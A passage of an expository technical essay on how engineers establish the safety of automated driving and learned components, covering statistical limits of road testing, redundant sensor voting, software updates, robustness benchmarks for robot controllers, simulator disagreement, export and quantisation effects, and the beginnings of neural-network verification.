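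Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. After *k* deaths, the estimated rate has a relative uncertainty of about ±1.96/√*k*, so an estimate accurate to within 20 percent needs about 96 deaths. At the American rate, that is 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet that was 20 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive about five billion miles to have an even chance of showing it with 95 percent confidence.

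In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, Ladkin points out that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had reached the same conclusion in 1993. He concludes that road testing cannot show that automated cars are safer than human drivers now or in the near future, and he thinks the RAND calculations still hold. He is right about measuring death rates precisely, but fleets have since grown large enough to make his conclusion too strong for injuries and for a simple upper limit on deaths.

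A company that has not yet sold any cars still faces the full problem, which Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call the "approval trap" in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They describe how BMW validated a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, while the driver looks elsewhere. In their made-up accident statistics, human drivers cause a severe or fatal injury 1.5 times in ten million hours. To show that its system was no worse, BMW would have to build it and then drive it for 20 million hours without causing such an injury.

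### Errors per image and failures per hour

The National Academies compare 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a required error rate of one in a billion, and conclude from this that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap. They give no unit for the one in a billion, which safety engineers normally state per hour of operation. An error rate per photograph is not directly comparable with a failure rate per hour.

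The 97.0 percent is also very probably a "top-5" score, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The committee cites a 2019 paper by Tan and Le, and no network of that time came near 97 percent with its first guess. An emergency braking system has to decide whether to stop, but a top-5 score counts the network as right even if it ranks "pedestrian" fourth, after "lamp post", "bicycle" and "letter box".

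To get from errors to failures per hour, an engineer has to know how often the error matters. Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities: how often a dangerous situation arises, the probability that the system then behaves wrongly, the probability that this causes a collision, and the probability that the collision causes an injury. Suppose a car needs its emergency brake once in 1,500 hours, half of the missed pedestrians are hit, and one in ten of those dies. (The figures are invented.) To keep deaths below one in a billion hours, the detector may then miss

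10⁻⁹ × 1,500 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.00003

of the pedestrians, or one in about 33,000. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers could show this with 100,000 encounters and no miss. That is a great deal of testing, but it is nothing like three billion hours.

An error rate per image cannot show whether a detector meets this target, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image tends to miss the same pedestrian in the next. If a network erred on 3 percent of images and its errors always lasted a whole encounter, it would miss 3 percent of pedestrians, a thousand times the target rate. Only tests on sequences of images can show how often a real detector misses a pedestrian for a whole encounter.

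Unnecessary braking needs a different calculation because it can happen at any moment, not only when a pedestrian appears. A camera that takes thirty images a second takes 108,000 an hour. A detector that reports a nonexistent pedestrian in one image in a million will therefore do so about every nine hours. If each false detection made the car brake, drivers would find this rate unacceptable, even though the detector avoids the error in 99.9999 percent of images.

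### Doubts about the tests themselves

All of these calculations assume that the test encounters resemble real ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, weight a network's errors by how often each input occurs in use, and call those weights the operational profile. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues that nobody can ever describe this profile perfectly for a car on open roads, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one. More tests narrow the statistical margin around the measured rate, but they don't correct for differences between the test set and real driving.

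Subjective logic is a way of including such doubts in the arithmetic. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use it to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. After *r* passed tests and *s* failed ones, an assessor divides her opinion of a claim into three parts:

- belief, *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief, *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty, 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

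The three add up to 1. With no tests, the uncertainty is 1 and the other two are 0. To get a single estimate, she usually adds half of the uncertainty to the belief.

Suppose a detector has to find at least 98 percent of pedestrians and passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests. Belief is 0.99495, disbelief is 0.0050 and uncertainty is 0.00005. The estimated detection rate is 99.50 percent, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval is 99.43 percent, well above the target.

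Now suppose the assessor sees a 1.5 percent chance that the labels are unreliable or the images unrepresentative, in which case the tests provide no evidence. Her estimate becomes 0.985 × 0.99498 + 0.015 × 0.5, or 98.76 percent. Uncertainty rises three-hundredfold to 0.015, the level she would have after about 131 fully trustworthy tests. The lower end of the interval falls to about 96.3 percent, so the detector no longer meets its target with the required confidence, even though it has failed no additional tests.

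That lower limit depends partly on the method. Subjective logic spreads the assessor's doubt smoothly around the estimate. If she treated "the tests are sound" and "the tests are worthless" as two separate possibilities, the estimate would still be 98.76 percent, but the lower limit would be about 99.4 percent, because a doubt of 1.5 percent is small enough to fall outside the interval. Under the same treatment, a doubt of 5 percent would reduce the limit to about 50 percent. An assessor should therefore be wary of any lower limit reported without an explanation of how doubts were included.

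The estimate itself does not have this weakness, but doubt about the tests limits how high it can go. With a 1.5 percent doubt, the estimate could not exceed 99.25 percent even if the detector passed a billion tests without a miss. For a target such as one miss in 33,000, the quality of the labels and the choice of images matter far more than the number of tests.

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found that single figures for common measures tend to overestimate how well a model performs. Fraunhofer's article about this work, *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, gives the example of a model that detected 98 percent of the objects it should have. A conservative estimate from the same tests is 96 percent, and accounting for the model's calibration lowers it to about 95 percent.

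### Starting with some knowledge

The 3/*n* limit doesn't take into account what engineers already know about their system's design. With Bayesian statistics, they can use that knowledge to choose an initial range of plausible failure rates, then adjust it as test results come in.

Treating every failure rate as equally plausible before testing hardly helps. Werling and colleagues estimate the rate as (failures + 1)/*T* after *T* hours, so 2,000 hours of lane-keeping without a failure give an estimate of one failure in 2,000 hours. The same assumption implies that a system that has run for *T* hours without a failure will survive another *t* hours with probability *T*/(*T* + *t*), so after those 2,000 hours there is an even chance of a failure in the next 2,000.

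Stronger starting beliefs can greatly lower the failure rate expected after testing. Conventional software may contain no dangerous faults, and an engineer who has checked a small program line by line may be 90 percent sure that it doesn't. If the program then runs for 30,000 hours without failing, its expected failure rate is at most about 1.3 per million hours, whatever the rate would be if it were faulty. Without the 90 percent belief, the figure would be one per 30,000 hours, about 25 times higher.

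This works for the controller that operates the brake but not for the detector. Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures of learned models are so easy to find that nobody can believe a model is perfect. An engineer who has seen her detector miss people knows that its failure rate is above zero, but not how high it is. Ladkin thinks Bayesian calculations would give much the same results as RAND's, and for learned components he is probably right.

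Evidence of robustness is another kind of prior knowledge. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes a reliability model for classifiers that combines this evidence with the operational profile, so that a test on one image also counts as evidence about images very close to it. Each test then provides more information, but the model still requires an operational profile.

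### Getting more from each test

Engineers can also choose their tests better. Werling and colleagues compare two ways of finding out which of four conditions shorten the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle pushing into the lane. The conditions are the vehicle's offset, its angle, the speed of the BMW, and rain. One hypothetical team sets every condition to its low value and raises one at a time, running 100 tests in all. Another tries all sixteen combinations six times each, for 96 tests.

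The first team concludes that the angle does not matter, but the second finds that it does, with margins of error about a third smaller from slightly fewer tests. The data come from a known formula, which shows why the first team missed the effect. With each condition coded as −1 (low) or +1 (high), the angle *x*₂ and the speed *x*₃ contribute −2*x*₂ − 2*x*₂*x*₃. At low speed, *x*₃ is −1 and the two terms cancel. The angle therefore matters only at high speed, and the first team never set both to high in the same test. A team that tested dark clothing only by day could miss its effect in the same way.

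Testers can also learn more by measuring how close each test came to failing. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to plan for floods higher than any on record, estimates the chance of an extreme event from less extreme ones. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian 10,000 times without hitting anyone, but stops less than two metres away in 100 of these tests. If that two-metre threshold is extreme enough, the probability that a stop inside it is more than *y* metres inside it is roughly (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*), where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape of the tail.

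If *σ* is 0.3 metres and *ξ* is close to zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*). The chance of using up the full two metres is then 0.0013 in each of these close stops, or about one in 79,000 over all encounters. The same 10,000 tests could show only that the car hits fewer than one pedestrian in 3,300 under the 3/*n* rule.

A hundred close stops determine the curve's shape, *ξ*, only to within about 0.2 either way, so the estimated collision rate is still largely a guess. With the same *σ*, the car hits one pedestrian in 6,900 if *ξ* is 0.2, but never hits anyone if *ξ* is −0.2, because the tail then ends after 1.5 metres.

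A bigger problem for the pedestrian detector is that its worst failures may not lie on the curve. Extreme value theory suits a quantity that worsens gradually, such as braking distance, but a detector that fails to recognise someone doesn't produce a series of ever closer stops before the collision. When SMIRK rejects a road worker as an anomaly, it doesn't brake at all. Werling and colleagues therefore model a sensor's errors, such as reporting an object slightly late, separately from its failures, in which it misses the object altogether, and estimate how often the failures occur by counting them.

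### Three sensors and a vote

The National Academies suggest adding radar and lidar in case the camera fails. BMW's version has three sensor channels, and the car brakes when at least two of them detect something. A single channel therefore can't prevent the car from braking or make it brake when nothing is there.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Their formula for the probability of a miss, (misses + 1)/(tests + 2), gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

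*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ = 0.000011.

Testing the car as a black box would take about 91,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues round the difference to a hundredfold reduction in data.

The arithmetic is right, but the saving depends on the channels failing independently, and a few shared failures eliminate most of it. Suppose each channel misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000, and some of those misses occur in all three channels at once.

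| Share of misses common to all channels | Pedestrians missed by the vote | Saving compared with sealed-box testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 83,000 | 83 times |
| 1 percent | 1 in 31,000 | 31 times |
| 5 percent | 1 in 9,000 | 9 times |
| 10 percent | 1 in 4,800 | 5 times |

An engineer cannot determine from her 1,000 tests which row applies. If the three channels never all failed together in those tests, she can conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that joint failures occur in fewer than 3 encounters in 1,000. To show that they are rarer than one in 100,000, she would need 300,000 encounters, more than she would need for the sealed-box test that redundancy was meant to avoid.

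Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption for a "first analysis". They warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, which made them somewhat less realistic, and say that it is hard to estimate from rare failures how often channels fail together. The hundredfold saving is therefore an illustration, not something BMW measured.

BMW also has good reasons to expect that the channels will rarely fail together. Cameras, radar and lidar work by different physics, so a low sun that blinds one need not affect the others. The company can train the channels on separate data. It can also model known shared causes such as rain, and the traffic-jam system in the paper's running example does not drive in rain. Engineers can check whether the everyday errors of different channels are correlated, which takes far less data than waiting for joint failures.

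These arguments justify some reduction in testing, and a tenfold reduction seems easier to defend than a hundredfold one. They depend on knowing what the channels share, which is often the software that processes their data. In Tempe, the radar and the lidar both detected the woman with the bicycle, but the tracking program that used their data kept discarding her earlier positions, so a vote between the sensors would not have saved her. The same limit applies to guards around a learned component if they tend to fail when it does.

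### After an update

The *n* in 3/*n* is the number of hours one particular system has been tested. When a company retrains its detector, the old hours come from a detector that is no longer in the car, so strictly speaking *n* goes back to zero.

Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 12 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the 3/*n* rule shows that the version causes at most one death in four million miles, while American drivers cause one in 92 million. Even if the fleet drove for decades, no version would drive enough miles before being replaced to show that it is as safe as American drivers.

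Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the old evidence would be too strict. But keeping it requires a judgement about how likely the update is to have introduced a fault. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a new version has not introduced a fault that makes the car miss one pedestrian in 1,000. The remaining 1 percent adds 0.00001 to the expected probability of a miss. That is about equal to the total failure probability in BMW's voting example, so even a small doubt about an update can roughly double the estimated risk.

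BMW records the raw sensor data from its track tests and runs each new version of the software on the recordings. This works well for detection, because what a camera records before the car brakes does not depend on the detector. As with the school buses, it works less well once the new software moves the car differently. Reusing the recordings also makes them weaker evidence. If developers see which of the 1,000 encounters the software got wrong and retrain it until it handles them all correctly, a perfect score shows only that they have fixed those encounters. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data.

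If a company instead left its software unchanged until it had gathered enough miles to judge it, the fleet would keep driving with every fault found in the meantime. Few people would have wanted Waymo to wait like that after the first school bus incidents.

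## Laboratory experiments on trained models, simulators and machine-learning software

A fleet's record mixes many conditions. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian on a wet road at dusk, a week after an update, nobody can tell from the record whether the rain, the light or the new software caused the failure. In a laboratory, researchers can run the same system thousands of times, changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. They can experiment in the same way on the simulators engineers use for testing, and on the software that transfers a trained network from the developer's computer to the car.

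### Same training, different network

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training images but has no necessary connection with it, as the classifier for bears and dogs did with snow. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink was good evidence of cancer in the training images, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse, but it does not help to diagnose a patient whom no doctor has examined.

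Training the classifier again on the same images would not fix this, because the best-scoring network has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues focused on cases where the training data do not determine which features a network uses, which they call underspecification. If every pedestrian in a training set is in full view, one network might learn to look for legs and another for heads and shoulders, and both would do equally well on test images from the same source. Their results would differ only when part of a pedestrian was hidden, for example behind a parked car.

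Training is a search for a predictor *f* with a low average error *R*(*f*) = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], where *X* is an image, *Y* its correct label and *ℓ* the penalty for a wrong answer. The average covers only images like those in the training set. Many predictors may come close to the lowest possible *R*. Which of them training returns can depend on the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values.

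D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, varying only the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, artificially corrupted ones, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

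| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | BiT, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than twenty times as much. The standard deviation on pixelated photographs was 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. A developer could not have picked the better copies in advance, because accuracy on ordinary photographs was not clearly correlated with accuracy on corrupted ones.

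Retraining a detector can therefore change its weaknesses even in conditions that the new images have nothing to do with.

Underspecification can also affect calibration, which a cautious car depends on. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in the random start of their last training stage. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. An engineer who had measured calibration only with the familiar cameras would have missed this difference, although the test set for the fifth camera was small, at 287 images.

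### Robot controllers under changed conditions

These image classifiers are now old, and they only label pictures. More recent experiments use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Developers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models, changing one of seven things at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of image noise or the arrangement of the objects. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by three of the models, one of them in two versions.

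| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm starts elsewhere | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
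| Objects rearranged | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The four are within three points of each other under normal conditions, but up to 55 points apart when the camera moves. Removing the robot's wrist camera lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than two points in the standard test and by 43 points when the main camera moves. Some of these camera movements are large, since Fei and colleagues moved the main camera up to twice as far away. A carmaker that fits the same detector to a saloon and a van also changes the camera's position, though by much less.

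Fei and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on shortcuts. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it completed one group of tasks about as often as before. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to reach for the soup. The models had learned to associate movements with scenes, and this was enough to get a high score because the scene and the instruction always matched.

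In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including some newer ones, with 22 kinds of change at three strengths. They ran each model 13,400 times and compared each changed run with a normal run that had the same task and random seed. The models' success rates were between 79 and 97 percent under normal conditions and averaged between 39.7 and 62.7 percent under changed ones. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both completed exactly 95 percent of tasks under normal conditions, but 57.4 and 49.7 percent respectively when conditions changed.

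The models differed much more on individual changes. With one distracting clause added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5 percent of its normal successes and AVA-VLA kept 1.6 percent, while the other five models kept at least about 60 percent. This complicates the earlier finding about blank instructions, because an extra clause would not affect a model that ignored its instructions completely. OpenVLA-OFT apparently uses the text in some way, but not as its developers intended.

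The absolute losses in LIBERO-MOR may be too high. The model TBD-VLA lost about a third of its successes under mild motion blur, but hardly any more when Chen and colleagues tripled the width of the blur. Even the least harmful of the 22 changes reduced the models' successes by an average of 22 percent. Something common to all the changed runs, other than the intended change, may have caused part of the loss. The differences between models are more trustworthy, since all seven went through the same procedure.

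Real conditions also change together. If noise alone leaves 80 percent of a model's successes and a new camera position alone also leaves 80 percent, both together would leave 64 percent if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pair of changes and consistently found fewer successes than expected from independent effects. An engineer who tests a detector in rain and at night separately could therefore overestimate how well it works on rainy nights.

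### Larger models and more data

D'Amour and colleagues' results partly support many developers' expectation that these weaknesses will disappear as models grow and learn from more data. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of corrupted image. Accuracy varied less among its copies than among ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more when the contrast changed, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8. The comparison probably makes BiT look more consistent than it is, because its copies shared most of their training and the ResNet-50 copies shared none.

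To test the effect of more varied training data, Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful robot runs that they had generated under altered conditions. Its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. In tests with the camera moved, the rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, which nearly removes the problem. In tests where the arm started from a different position, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. The same software generated the training and test variations, so the improvement might be smaller for kinds of variation that the software does not produce.

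Newer models do better where the extra data helped least. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66 percent success when the arm starts in a different position, compared with 46.2 percent for the best model in Fei and colleagues' benchmark table. The gain came largely from having the model describe movements relative to what it currently observes instead of in fixed coordinates. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026) greatly reduces failures caused by visual changes but leaves weaknesses in following instructions and handling new starting positions.

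The optimists are therefore right that weaknesses can shrink within a year if developers know of them and can generate data for them. But it took a benchmark to reveal the problem with starting positions, since every model in the table above had scored over 94 percent without solving it. All these controllers are also much smaller than the largest language models, and bigger ones might do better. A detector in a car can't grow as much, because it has to process each image in a fraction of a second on the car's own chip.

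### One test in two simulators

Engineers test automated driving mostly in simulators, by running scenarios that describe a scene and how everything in it moves. The engineer chooses which quantities may vary, such as the car's speed and the point where a pedestrian steps out, and writes a rule for deciding whether a run passed. Choosing values at random wastes most runs on situations with no danger, so engineers often use a search algorithm. The algorithm scores each run by how close the car came to an accident, keeps the most dangerous scenarios, combines and slightly alters them, and runs the new scenarios.

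*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) used such a search to test PeVi, a system that detects pedestrians through a camera and warns the driver. A car drove along a straight road while one pedestrian crossed from the right. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. It looked for short times to collision and for small distances from the pedestrian to the car and to the warning area in front of it.

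Borg and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and kept 400 scenarios from each. All 800 ended in a collision or a near miss. They called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

| Scenarios | Same verdict in the other simulator | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 229 unsafe in PreScan | 78 | 151 |
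| 171 safe in PreScan | 133 | 38 |
| 236 unsafe in Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 24 |
| 164 safe in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 |

The verdict changed for 47 percent of the scenarios from PreScan and 6 percent of those from Pro-SiVIC. An engineer using only PreScan would have had to investigate 151 failures that Pro-SiVIC did not confirm, and only a test on a real road could show which simulator was right. Both searches revealed the same general weakness, with PeVi failing in every scenario where the car was travelling at 72 kilometres an hour or more.

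Most of the disagreement came from movement rather than vision. In 106 of the 151 scenarios, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi's detections changed in 83 scenarios, 45 in one direction and 38 in the other. The team had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes alike, but the pedestrians and their clothes still differed between the simulators, and one scene had mountains on the horizon.

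These rates would be lower for ordinary traffic, because the search had selected near-accident scenarios, where a difference of half a metre can change the result. But engineers most need simulators to be accurate in those scenarios.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) found a similar problem in systems that keep a car in its lane. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, they ran one such system in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47 percent of the failures that a search found in a single simulator also occurred in the others. When the search ran every scenario in two simulators and favoured scenarios on which both agreed, the share rose to 70 percent.

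*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would give a scenario the same verdict. One of the three scenarios tested was an emergency brake with a pedestrian crossing the road. The method used the fast simulator when the classifier predicted agreement and the slow one otherwise. Compared with using only the slow simulator, it found 2.1 times as many failures on average and needed 31 percent fewer slow runs. Choosing the simulator at random did not give the same benefit, so disagreements between the simulators must be at least partly predictable.

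The fast simulator, however, cannot test the pedestrian detector, because it gives the driving software the true position of every pedestrian. It can still test when the car brakes. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash had a similar weakness, since they assumed ideal sensors.

### The same test twice

Even in a single simulator, the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Software testers call such tests flaky. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between runs of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, even with the same starting conditions and events. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the causes include physics calculations, image rendering, and programs that run at the same time and do not always finish in the same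 order.

Estimates of how many tests this affects differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1 to 5 percent, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. The studies used different scenarios and definitions, so neither figure will apply to another company's tests.

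The driving software can vary as well. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) searched for failures in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and could not fully reproduce many of those it found. One main reason was that Apollo itself behaved differently from run to run. The simulator also slowed down over large numbers of tests.

Flaky tests make it hard to confirm a repair. Suppose a car hits a simulated pedestrian in one run out of five. If an engineer changes the software and runs the test once more, the car has an 80 percent chance of passing even if the change did nothing. She needs 14 runs in a row without a collision before she can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate has fallen. Some teams discard flaky tests instead, as the 2022 study did when it built its dataset. This makes the results more consistent, but it may remove the situations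 in which the car narrowly avoids an accident.

### Simulation and the physical world

There is much less evidence on how test results in simulation compare with those from a physical vehicle. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones have behaved differently in simulated and real tests, but gives no rates. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone. But the study checked those predictions against a digital twin, which is itself a detailed simulation.

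Using several simulators helps an engineer find errors that only one of them makes, but not errors that they all share. If none of them reproduces the glare of headlights on a wet road, the detector may pass every simulated test and still fail in those conditions. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, lists a lack of relevance to real use and a lack of good measures of test coverage among the weaknesses of simulation and testing.

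The National Academies point out that developers often train on simulated images because real images of rare and dangerous scenes are hard to collect, and that the difference between simulated and real images is a kind of distribution shift. The SMIRK team trained and tested its brake in the same simulator, so its results don't measure how much performance the brake would lose on a real road.

To measure the gap between simulated and real tests of an emergency brake, engineers could drive a car towards a dummy on a test track, reproduce each run in the simulator, and count how often the results differ. This is practical for a few hundred runs. It would show whether the simulator is roughly accurate for braking in those conditions, but not whether it is accurate in the rare cases where people most want to use it.

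### From the training software to the car's chip

Developers usually train a detector with a general software framework on powerful computers, then export it to an exchange format. A compiler translates the exported network into instructions for the chip in the car. Exporting and compiling can each change the detector's output, even without retraining.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common file format for moving networks between tools. An ONNX file lists a network's operations, such as adding, multiplying and resizing, and the numerical values set by training. The tool that writes the file and the tool that reads it must implement each operation the same way. For example, suppose a program shrinks a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 80 and 90 to a row of two. One common convention takes the first and third pixels and gives 10 and 80. Another samples halfway between the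 pixels in each pair and gives 15 and 85. A third keeps the two end pixels and gives 10 and 90. All three are reasonable, but a network trained with one will receive slightly different images if the software in the car uses another.

Compilers also rearrange calculations to make them faster, which can change the result because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A network performs millions or billions of such additions. On a chip with many processors, their order can vary between two runs on the same image, unless the developers choose settings that fix the order, which may slow the network down. A network with fixed parameters is therefore only approximately repeatable in practice. Rounding can also undermine mathematical proofs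 about a network if they assume exact arithmetic.

Larger differences can come from quantisation, which replaces a network's precise numbers with coarser ones so that it runs faster and uses less memory. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so if a layer's numbers range from −8 to 8, the values are about 0.06 apart. Developers often choose the range by running sample images through the network, and the chip then sets any number outside the range to the nearest limit. If the samples include no oncoming headlights, the numbers that headlights produce may fall outside the range.

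Most of these differences are tiny and change a detection only when its score is already close to the threshold. But even a small effect can matter in a safety-critical system. A loss of 0.1 percentage points would look negligible on an image benchmark, but it could mean that the detector misses one more pedestrian in 1,000. The brake in the earlier example may miss only one pedestrian in 33,000, so these additional misses alone would be about 33 times its limit.

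The connections between programs can fail too. When Borg and colleagues linked PeVi to Pro-SiVIC, the receiving program was too slow and lost a fifth of the messages. They noticed the loss, ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. In a car, a slow chip would delay the response. Chen and colleagues simulated such a delay by holding back each robot command for five steps. The seven models then succeeded only 15.7 to 44.5 percent as often as normal.

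A working group in the ONNX community is developing a safety-related profile, a restricted version of the format for safety-critical systems. The group aims to define the permitted operations precisely enough that engineers can check an implementation against the definition. For resizing, the definition would state exactly which points to sample and how to round the result. An assessor could then check whether the software in the car computes the network that the developers trained, much like checking whether ordinary code meets its specification.

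This is one of the few cases where a learned component has an exact specification. The trained network gives a reference answer for any image, so engineers can compare it with the version on the chip without labelling the images. If they run ten million road images through both and every detection agrees, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about three in ten million on the rate of differences for similar images. A precise exchange format would make any differences easier to trace. It would not improve the detector itself, so the version on the chip would still miss any road workers that the trained network misses.

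### How often the conditions occur

None of these experiments measures how often a system fails in use. Experimenters can measure the miss rate in one kind of situation by repeating it, but how often that situation occurs on the road depends on where and when people drive. The search that found PeVi's 229 undetected pedestrians in 400 PreScan scenarios was designed to find failures, so the resulting 57 percent is not an estimate of how often PeVi misses pedestrians on the road.

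Chen and colleagues gave each of their 22 changes equal weight and say that a user with different conditions may need a different ranking. For example, π0.5 had the best average under changed conditions, but it completed only about 33 percent of tasks with motion blur, compared with 97 percent in normal conditions. TBD-VLA completed about 65 percent with blur and 95.5 percent in normal conditions. If blur were the only disturbance, TBD-VLA would be the better choice when blur affected more than about one task in 22. This threshold is uncertain because the two models differed by only three runs out of 200 in normal conditions.

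An engineer choosing between two pedestrian detectors could use images from cars already on the road to estimate what share are blurred, because software can measure blur without knowing what is in the picture. She could do the same for darkness or rain. The frequency of a condition such as unusual clothing is harder to estimate, because she first needs software that reliably finds the people wearing it.

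## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

A test shows what a network does with one input, and an engineer has to guess what it would do with similar ones. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including those that are never tested. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs.

An engineer gives a verifier the trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. For the pedestrian detector, the set might be every image that differs from one photograph by at most one step of brightness in each pixel, and the property might be that the detector still reports the pedestrian. The verifier searches for an input in the set that breaks the property. It returns a counterexample if it finds one, reports that the property holds if it can show that no counterexample exists, and stops without an answer if it runs out of time. A verifier is sound if every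 property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*), so it passes on positive sums and outputs zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny example with one input, *x*, and two such neurons:

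*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to calculate an interval for each neuron in turn. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that *y* lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The output actually never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. The interval method does not account for this because it lets the neurons vary independently, although both depend on *x*.

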